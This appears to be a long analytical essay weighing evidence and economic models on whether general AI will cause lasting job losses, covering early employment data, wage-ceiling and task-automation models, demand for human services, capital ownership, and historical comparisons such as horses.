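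The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on METR's measure with the length they complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the length on METR's scale was 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own research and 41 times Google's figure. Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of benchmark scores, so the ratios are rough. Employees may also give AI some impossible tasks, which would lower its success rate. But measurement alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

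Even so, AI performance on real work is rising quickly. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working without help, finished 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

### How many people use it

AI has reached workplaces much faster than electricity did. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* cites a survey in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

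These figures are a much weaker measure of adoption than the share of factory capacity running on electricity, because someone who once asked a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user. In another survey, from late 2024, nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, but only 23% had used it for work in the previous week and 9% used it for work every day. A firm whose staff use chatbots may not have changed how it divides up work or how many people it employs.

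Fairlie and Wu (2026) suggest in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on new graduates to be detectable. If so, studies that stop in 2024 or 2025 could easily have found no effect because any effects were still small.

### Effects on employment so far

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age within the same firm in the same month. This comparison would show an effect if a firm cut its young programmers by more than its young workers in less exposed jobs, but not if high interest rates made it cut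 all its staff by a tenth.

In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The number of these young workers had dropped by 6% since late 2022, while the number of older workers in the same occupations had grown by 6 to 9%. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks and grew where people mostly used it as an aid. Pay hardly changed. In occupations with few college graduates, the employment gap between exposed and unexposed workers extended up to age 40.

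The researchers revised the study in August 2026. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that a simpler measure of the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mostly because firms hired fewer young people. The article also lists new cautions that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys, and that it depends more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. The revision also weakens the 2025 version's finding that exposure to AI did not meaningfully predict young people's employment before language models spread.

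Fairlie and Wu looked for the same harm in the monthly household survey from which the government calculates unemployment, and did not find it. They compared recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

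Both results could be right. Suppose a graduate who would once have become a programmer now works in a shop. The graduate is missing from the payroll study's count of workers in the exposed occupation, but the household survey counts them as employed. Something similar happened to the young women who could no longer become telephone operators. The household survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

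Estimates for office workers as a whole have similar problems. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. The number had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring less rather than laying people off, but said that high interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the shortfall. A loss of 700,000 is about 2% in three and a half years, well below the rate at which people retire.

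Workers seldom report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. Across the whole workforce, 3% would be almost five million people, about 25 times the number of lay-offs that employers have attributed to AI, by The Economist's count. Employers may be hiding AI's role, or workers may be blaming AI for job losses that had other causes. Neither source counts young people who were never hired.

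Economy-wide trackers show little sign of AI's effects so far. The Budget Lab at Yale found no sharp break in the mix of occupations after ChatGPT's release. In September, the economist Berger (2026) thought the American labour market's recovery was regaining momentum (*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*).

Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation in decline. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump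 is an unlikely cause.

Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who changed jobs in these countries reached technical support, customer success, or software and data work, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Figures from the Philippines seem to contradict this. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* cites Fortune's reporting that employment in the country's call centres nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI helps firms trade work across borders by lowering language barriers. If she is right, American workers could lose jobs partly to Filipino workers who use AI. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and call-centre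 employment can fall worldwide while it grows in one country.

A fall of 5.3% in about two and a half years is just over 2% a year. Even in call centres, the decline has so far been about as fast as the long decline in farming's share of employment. Employers could have achieved it entirely by not replacing some of the people who left.

### Capability and adoption

Optimists can accept METR's figures and still expect slow change, because firms have seldom been quick to use machines that could do a job. Deming and colleagues concluded from the history of steam and electricity that any disruption from AI would take many decades. The gap Naam found between tests and real work supports their conclusion.

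Reliability is one reason for the gap. Suppose that a task takes a person $h$ hours and that checking AI's attempt takes $c$ hours. If AI succeeds with probability $p$, and the person does the task from scratch whenever it fails, the average human time per task is

$$c + (1-p)\,h$$

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and checking an AI's attempt at it takes one. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, a person who tried AI first and redid the failures would spend 4.1 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the work alone. At October's 46%, the average falls to 3.2 hours, and at 90% it would be 1.4 hours. A model can therefore improve for years without saving anybody time, then save a great deal within a few months of passing the break-even point. This explains why large gains in ability have had small effects on jobs so far, but it also means small effects now are poor evidence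 of small effects later.

The other causes of delay apply to AI unevenly. Steam spread slowly because engines were expensive to run and their price fell slowly. An office that wants a language model already has the computers and internet connection it needs. Reorganisation is still an obstacle, because a firm has to give AI access to its records, decide who answers for the AI's mistakes and change jobs that it designed for people. Some of that work may go faster than rebuilding a factory did, but nobody has measured how much faster.

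Three developments would show that slow adoption was no longer holding AI back. The 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 would spread to people in their thirties and forties, including those with degrees. Workers exposed to AI would lose their jobs more often. So far, the Cleveland Fed has found only that they take longer to find new ones. Call-centre employment would fall much faster than 2% a year. Researchers should be able to see the first of these changes fairly quickly, because Stanford and ADP are building a live dashboard of entry-level employment (Lichtenberg 2026, *'It's not going away'*).

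A fast decline in an occupation would look much like a slow one at first. Firms that expected to need half as many people in five years would probably start by not hiring, so in the first year their workforce would shrink by little more than the number who retired or quit. The difference would show up in employment data only when firms began to dismiss experienced workers. By then, people who had planned a career in the occupation would have little time to prepare for another.

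## What changes if machines can do every task

When machines took over people's work in the past, those people or their children recovered by moving to tasks that machines could not do. Some spinners became weavers, and young women who would once have become telephone operators became secretaries. Cheap goods also helped workers, because customers used the money they saved to buy other things, which people had to make. Even the most automated industries still need people. In June 2026 the economist Philip Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that capital receives only about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics, counting the whole supply chain. The other half goes to workers.

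General AI could leave displaced workers with no tasks to move to that machines can't do. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $2. An employer who cares only about the result will not pay a person more than $2 for that hour. If sales triple, the employer can buy all the extra work from machines, so pay rises above $2 only if machines run short and their owners can charge more. If the machine's cost falls to $1, the most a person can earn for that hour also falls to $1.

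The machine's cost includes everything the employer spends on using it. If somebody paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking the machine's work, that adds $2 to the machine's own $2 cost, so the ceiling on pay is $4. The ceiling can also be close to what people earn now. If a machine costs $49 an hour, a programmer earning $50 an hour could keep the job by taking a 2% pay cut.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and argue that new occupations only combine old tasks in new ways. Prompt engineering, for example, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and deciding whether to try again. An AI that could do every small task could probably do new occupations too. This assumes that AI can also combine the tasks, which seems to be harder, since in METR's tests, models succeed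 less often on longer tasks.

*What will remain for people to do* gives three reasons people might stay in paid work even if AI outperforms them at every task: comparative advantage, customers' preference for a human, and decisions that seem to need human moral judgement. Other economists expect a few hard tasks, or physical work, to keep people valuable.

### Comparative advantage

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose that a machine rents for $20 an hour and can either translate contracts or clean hotel rooms:

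| | Person, per hour | Machine, per hour | Machine's cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts translated | 1 | 100 | $0.20 |
| Rooms cleaned | 1 | 10 | $2 |

Suppose a machine is better than people at both translating and cleaning, but its lead is smaller in cleaning. While machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for translating and leave the cleaning to people. But if a hotel can get a room cleaned by machine for $2, a cleaner who does one room an hour earns at most $2 an hour. If the machine's rent drops from $20 to $5 an hour, the cleaner earns at most 50 cents. That is still more than the 5 cents an hour the cleaner could earn by translating.

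The cleaner's lower wage can still buy more machine-made goods, because their prices fall even further. An hour's work used to buy one translated contract and now buys ten. But machines can't make land cheaper in the same way. A flat that rents for $500 a month takes 250 hours of work at $2 an hour and 1,000 hours at 50 cents, which is more hours than there are in a month.

Computing power is scarce at the moment. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second, and Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that measure, all the world's AI computers could match between ten thousand and a million brains, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 12 to 18 years to match the workforce.

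AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many tasks. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. The ceiling on pay for such tasks is therefore already very low, and comparative advantage would push people towards work that takes AI a lot of computing.

Restrepo also explains why machines would eventually do some of even the tasks best suited to people. If machines only translated and people only cleaned, the number of translated contracts would grow without limit while the number of clean rooms stayed the same. Eventually another clean room would be worth more than another hundred contracts, and the owners would switch some machines to cleaning.

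### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Restrepo's model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and feeding people. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and academic economics. He assumes that AI can do all of it with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines then take over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and the wage of a worker with skill $s$ settles at

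$$W(s) = A \times \text{CEU}(s)$$

Here $A$ is the extra output from one more unit of computing power, and CEU, the skill's "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace the worker in the task that is hardest for computers. This is the same wage ceiling as before, with the machine's cost measured in computing power.

Some supplementary work is never automated because the people who do it earn less than automating it would cost. If their wages rose above that cost, it would pay to automate their work.

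Total wages stop growing once machines can do all the bottleneck work, but output doesn't. Suppose that replacing the whole workforce takes 100 units of computing power and that each unit produces $1 of output:

| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $1,100 | $100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | $10,100 | $100 | 1% |

If the same workers had earned $60 before general AI, they would be two-thirds better off in every row, even the last, where they receive 1% of income. A forecast that labour's share will go to zero therefore does not imply that workers will become poor, except in comparison with the owners of the computers.

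Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before general AI. If a group of workers set up a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they would earn at least what they earned before, so employers elsewhere would have to pay at least as much in total. The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In reality the zone would also need land, energy and machinery, and would have to pay whatever the AI economy was willing to pay for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the problem is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of these resources. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

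The guarantee also applies only to the total. People with a rare skill earn a premium because bottleneck work cannot proceed without them, and they lose it when AI learns the last task that needs the skill. If computing power limits AI progress, they lose the premium gradually. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, their pay can drop suddenly.

### A few hard tasks

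The optimists' best argument against all this may be that AI will leave a few tasks undone, and that those tasks will become very valuable. Korinek and Suh model this with an economy that needs many different tasks and cannot easily replace one with another. Machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Output is

$$Y = A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi}{K}\right)^{r} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{1-\Phi}{L}\right)^{r}\right]^{-1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sigma} - 1$$

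where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A$ is the level of technology and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. People are scarce as long as Φ is below $K/(K+L)$. Above that point machines and people are interchangeable, and both earn $A$.

In one of their examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Setting $A$ and $L$ to 1, the formula gives:

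| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 83% of tasks, because the rest of the economy depends on the tasks that only people can do. Then too many people crowd into too few tasks, and wages lose the whole gain. An economist in this economy when machines did 80% of the tasks could look back on a long history in which automation had always raised pay.

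This example holds capital fixed, but in reality higher returns would lead people to build more machines, which would raise wages again. With an unlimited supply of machines and an elasticity of 0.5, the wage would be 100 times $A$ when people still did 10% of the tasks, and 10,000 times $A$ when they did 1%. Once they did none, it would fall back to $A$, however much people had saved and invested. It therefore matters a great deal whether a definition of general AI requires machines to do "most" work or "all" of it.

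Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, with some hard tasks left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

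With their starting values, the wage collapses from 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of 64%, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. The final wage is also what people would earn in this economy without machines. Restrepo's guarantee does not rule out such a fall, because his starting point is an economy without computing power, and today's workers already gain a lot from being scarce relative to machines.

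The collapse need not be permanent. Korinek and Suh keep technology fixed in these simulations, but if AI also speeds up research, $A$ rises and wages rise with it. For wages to return to 1.4, $A$ would have to become 2.8 times as large.

If hard tasks never run out, wages depend on how fast machines take over the other tasks. With the same values, long-run wage growth is fastest when the human share of tasks shrinks by 9% a year. Wages grow more slowly if the share shrinks faster than that, and they collapse above 18% a year. When Korinek and Suh add scarce minerals that earn 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario with slow automation.

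Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a similar model to study output in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the hard tasks weak links, because unlimited amounts of everything else cannot make up for a shortage of one essential task. They estimate that American productivity would have grown 87% less since 1950 if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did then. Machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, so most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks.

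In one model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that limit output even when others are automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still decide which matrix to invert.

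These simulations forecast output rather than wages, and they base their pace on past automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sees weak links as the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it do. But the two groups also disagree about how long the weak links will last, which data from before 2023 can't settle. Choosing which hypothesis to test is itself a task, and METR has found that models are improving at work of this kind.

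Hard tasks also help only the people who can do them. When Korinek and Suh let workers in their model have different skills, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earned more and more, while automation sharply reduced the value of most people's work. So while AI can do most tasks but not all, bottlenecks are a good reason to expect average pay to hold up, but a much weaker reason to expect typical pay to do so. They are no reason to expect either to hold up once AI can do every task.

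### Physical work

Many of the tasks that are hard for machines could be physical. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or picking up a cup, often take far more computing power than mathematics does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds this to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks need much more computing power. People can then keep the physical bottleneck work for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income. They keep this work permanently only if some physical task remains impossible for machines or the supply of computing power stops growing.

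Physical work could in principle support high wages. In the example with ten times as much capital as labour, if people did only the 30% of tasks that were physical, the wage would be about 4.5 times its level without machines. But that calculation assumes that anyone can do any remaining task. A 55-year-old accountant cannot easily become a roofer, and the younger accountants who could would compete with existing roofers.

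Machines can also take over physical work one trade at a time. Waymo's driverless taxis already carry passengers in some American cities, on mapped roads and in cars built for the purpose. Each such machine limits how much people in its trade can earn, long before a robot can do every trade.

### Demand for human service

All the models so far assume that customers care only about the result. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, disputes this in *What will be scarce?* He expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the person, as with a therapist, a teacher or a tailor. The same work done by a machine would be a different product, so the machine's cost would not cap the person's pay.

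Imas bases his argument on how people's spending changes as they get richer. He cites research that attributes more than 75% of the historical movement of work between farming, industry and services to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education. If AI makes goods cheap, everyone's income will buy more, and more of their money should go to human services.

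His main example is coffee. Starbucks automated much of its work, then reversed course and hired more baristas because customers liked the hospitality. An opinion article about his work in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly notes that there are more baristas than ever, even though home espresso machines are widespread.

The survival of baristas alongside coffee machines is limited evidence that people will pay for human work when machines can do every task. Baristas also clear tables and deal with complaints, which coffee machines cannot do, so their jobs may have survived because machines could do only part of the work. Rich people's spending is limited evidence for a similar reason. They hire human tutors and nannies today partly because no machine does the job equally well, and we cannot tell how many would still pay extra for a human if a machine did.

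An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests the preference more directly. People bid for art prints, some made by humans and some with AI involvement. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and an AI-generated print by 21%. The preference seems real, at least for art. It may not extend to insurance brokers, and Imas told Patel that economists have almost no data on the question. He would ask customers how much less they would pay for a service if a machine did one particular part of it, such as giving a patient a diagnosis.

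In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell gives Imas's side a precise form before arguing against it. Suppose that people get satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$ according to

$$u = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

$N$ measures how much satisfaction machine-made goods could ever provide, which depends on how many kinds of goods there are. Prices follow from how much people value a little more of each, so labour's share of spending is

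$$\frac{L\,e^{-L}}{L\,e^{-L} + K\,e^{-K/N}}$$

The table sets $L$ to 1 and increases the quantity of machine-made goods. In the middle column $N$ stays at 1, and in the last column inventors add new goods fast enough for $N$ to grow in step with $K$.

| Machine-made goods | Labour's share, same kinds of goods | Labour's share, ever more kinds of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
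| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

In the middle column, people have had enough of machine-made goods and spend nearly all their money on each other's work. Trammell thinks the last column is more realistic. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Coca-Cola's original drink has a fixed identity and loyal customers, but its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as other drinks appeared. AI could invent new goods faster than people ever did.

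His other objection is that people have limited time. If machines can offer a much more enjoyable way to spend an evening, people may not go to a human concert even if it is free. He also lists things besides human services that will stay scarce, such as beaches and historical artefacts, and others on which rich people might spend without limit, such as longer lives or armies.

Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. Imas would reply that performers are the wrong comparison, because a doctor whose software does all the paperwork and diagnosis would still count as relational if patients paid more to hear the results from a person. His claim is also more modest than the one Trammell criticises, since he accepts that labour's share may fall and says only that it will stay substantial.

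I think Trammell has the stronger argument about labour's share, because new goods have so often taken over spending in the past. Wages in human services could still be high in absolute terms if the owners of machines were rich enough and wanted enough of those services. But pay would also depend on how many people were competing for the work. Serving coffee, for example, takes little training, so if most displaced office workers turned to it, they would bid down one another's wages.

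Some jobs could stay human because of law or custom rather than customer preference. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", with judges and priests as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. There are few judges and priests, so a society that relied on this would also have to reserve much other work for people and accept lower output.

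### Who owns the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel agree with the optimists that accumulating capital raised wages in the past, because machines needed people to run them. They think general AI will end this, because robots remain useful without extra workers. The share of income going to the owners of capital would then approach 100%. If that happened, people's incomes would depend mostly on what they own.

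Ownership is much less equal than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which would not earn much from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might reach 0.95 if all income came from capital. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

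They expect inequality to keep growing after that, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies closed to small investors. They conclude that a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent this.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the vanishing labour share and the tax. He argues that the essay he is criticising mixes separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Wear matters because owners cannot spend the income that goes on replacing old machines, but it probably isn't enough to preserve labour's share. After the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines yield 50% of their value each year and lose 10% to wear, so owners still keep four-fifths of the return.

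Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One important assumption here is that today's property rights would survive once machines could do every task. Trammell and Patel do discuss whether democracy would last, and argue that if it did, redistribution would be easier than it is now because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But a voter whose labour nobody needs has less to bargain with, and Trammell and Patel admit that taxing capital would be difficult because its owners could move it abroad.

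Their argument about inequality applies even if wages rise. In the last row of the example based on Restrepo's model, workers earn two-thirds more than before, while the owners of computers receive 99% of all income.

### How general AI is now

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best measures of how much paid work AI can already do from start to finish. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and compares the results with the professionals' work. In October 2025 the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next models in its table.

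The index covers only remote work, so it leaves out nursing, building, cooking and all other jobs that must be done in person. It also tests AI on freelance projects, which have a written brief and a finished product. It doesn't measure how well AI could do other things most employees do, such as working with the same colleagues for years, noticing problems nobody has asked them to solve, and answering for the consequences. Restrepo's definition of general AI requires computers to be able to do every kind of work, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI was general.

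Even with a success rate of 41.3%, AI can already affect freelancers' pay. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while running an AI agent and checking its work costs $80. A client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails pays $432 on average.

At the 2025 success rate the same client would have paid $665, so hiring the freelancer directly was cheaper. The wage ceiling now applies to the two projects in five that AI can do. Freelancers can still charge what they did before on the other three in five, unless those who have lost work to AI start competing for these projects.

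## Whether general AI belongs with past technologies

In the last step of their argument, the optimists treat AI as one more technology like the others. This is a forecast from a reference class. Someone who forecasts this way ignores most details of the new case and counts how often similar past cases turned out well. For example, an insurer that has never seen a new driver on the road sets her premium by how often people of her age have crashed.

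The method's weak point is the choice of class, because every case belongs to many classes. The driver may be 22, live in a quiet village and own a sports car, and each of those groups has a different accident rate. The insurer can get round this because it has records of many 22-year-old villagers with sports cars, but nobody has records of many general AIs. General AI would belong to the class of new technologies, which have never caused lasting mass unemployment. It would also belong to the tiny class of machines that can do all the paid work of whoever they replace, and horses are the best-documented workers replaced by such machines.

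### How many cases the record holds

The censuses of England and Wales since 1871 and of the United States since 1880 together cover 28 decades, and machines did not put people out of work for good in either country. But these decades are not separate trials, because many of the same inventions reached both countries and some took decades to spread. The tractor, for example, took half a century, so it affected five American decades.

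Counting large shifts makes more sense. Deming and colleagues show two in the United States, which were the decline of farm work between 1880 and 1970 and the decline of blue-collar work between 1960 and 2010. The decline of office support work may be a third, because secretarial and billing jobs have lost more than half of their share of employment since 1990.

A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the counting matters. If $s$ out of $n$ past cases turned out well, and the forecaster knew nothing beforehand, then

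$$P(\text{next case turns out well}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

| What counts as a case | Turned out well | Forecast for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Each decade in each country | 28 of 28 | 97% |
| Each large shift since the censuses began | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| The same, plus British hand spinning | 3 of 4 | 67% |

The last row counts hand spinning as a failure because many parishes still had too little work for women sixty years after the machines arrived. These percentages are too crude to use as forecasts, but they show that the record provides much less evidence than 150 years of tables suggest. The formula also assumes that the next case, general AI, belongs to the same class as the others, which is the point in dispute.

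### Alarms that came to nothing

Optimists also cite past predictions that failed. ITIF wrote in 2017 that forecasts of human redundancy were probably overstated, "as they always have been". As Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, alarm about machines goes back at least to the Luddites of the 1810s. Three later alarms come up most often.

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" but thought it would be temporary. He predicted that by 2030 living standards would be four to eight times as high and people would work 15 hours a week. Income per person in Britain and America has already passed four times its 1930 level. Keynes was wrong mainly about how much leisure people would take, as full-time workers still work more than twice the hours he expected.

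In 1964, amid fears that automated factories would produce more than people could buy, President Johnson set up a commission on automation. Unemployment then fell from 5.2% that year to 3.5% in 1969, but the commission is a poor example of a failed alarm. Autor's 2015 paper notes that it concluded automation did not threaten total employment, and that it recommended a guaranteed minimum income because some people were not sharing in the gains.

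The economist Wassily Leontief made the most radical prediction when he compared workers with horses in 1983. Horses' labour had seemed safe from technology for decades until engines replaced it, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. US employment then rose from 101 million in 1983 to 137 million in 2000. Leontief was wrong about the computers of his time, but he gave no date, and those computers could do only what a programmer had spelled out.

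Only one of the three alarms predicted what pessimists now predict about general AI. Its failure is good evidence that people underestimate how much work is left after a machine takes over some of it, but weak evidence about what would happen if a machine took over all of it.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case for grouping AI with past technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

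In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine the occupation where AI has advanced furthest. They divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%, apparently because deciding and checking limited how much could be released. Employment of software engineers is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, according to Federal Reserve economists they cite.

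They think farm jobs disappeared because people can eat only so much, whereas the world's demand for software has grown a millionfold. The number of jobs is output divided by output per worker, so if AI makes engineers 30% more productive, the number of engineering jobs stays the same as long as customers want 30% more software. If deciding and checking sped up as much as writing code has, customers would have to want eight times as much software to keep those jobs.

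Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this, because somebody has to answer for software that fails. They add that society can require human accountability by law even if AI becomes reliable. That is a reasonable prediction, but such a requirement would protect fewer jobs than it seems to. If AI did everything else, one engineer could take responsibility for the work that a hundred do now.

Their case about timing is stronger. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that whether a new model disappoints or impresses is not evidence for or against their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. The AI Futures Project, which forecast in *AI 2027* that AI would transform the world within a decade, disagrees, arguing in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI would spread quickly.

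But even slow adoption would not show that AI belongs with past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not imply continuity with the past. Slower adoption gives workers more time to adjust, but whether there are jobs for them to move into depends on what AI can do once it is everywhere.

### Machines that can learn the new jobs

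The case for treating general AI differently from past technologies is that earlier machines could not learn the jobs people moved to afterwards. The spinning machine, the power loom, the tractor and the automatic telephone exchange replaced muscle or a fixed routine, and the exchange, for example, could not learn to type.

Deming and colleagues note that modern AI differs from earlier software because it learns from data instead of following explicit instructions. They still class it as a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity. But that label would also fit an AI that could do every job in the economy, because it does not depend on who does the new work. Steam and electricity had a wide range of uses but could not replace people in every kind of work.

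theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a newsletter post, describes how AI could take over new work. A company pays people to let it record them doing a job, then adds the recordings to the data that trains its next model. Any new occupation would then belong to people only until the next model or two. Past occupations lasted much longer. People still design aeroplanes more than a century after the Wright brothers.

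Nobody has shown that this method works for every job. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that companies don't have to develop AI for full automation and could build more tools that make people better at their jobs, but concede that economic incentives favour automation.

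### What the horse counts would have predicted

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published counts of the horses and mules on American farms back to 1840. Dividing them by the population gives the last column:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | For every 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | 25 |
| 1880 | 12.2 million | 24 |
| 1900 | 21.5 million | 28 |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | 26 |
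| 1920 | 25.2 million | 24 |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 11 |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 5 |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 2 |

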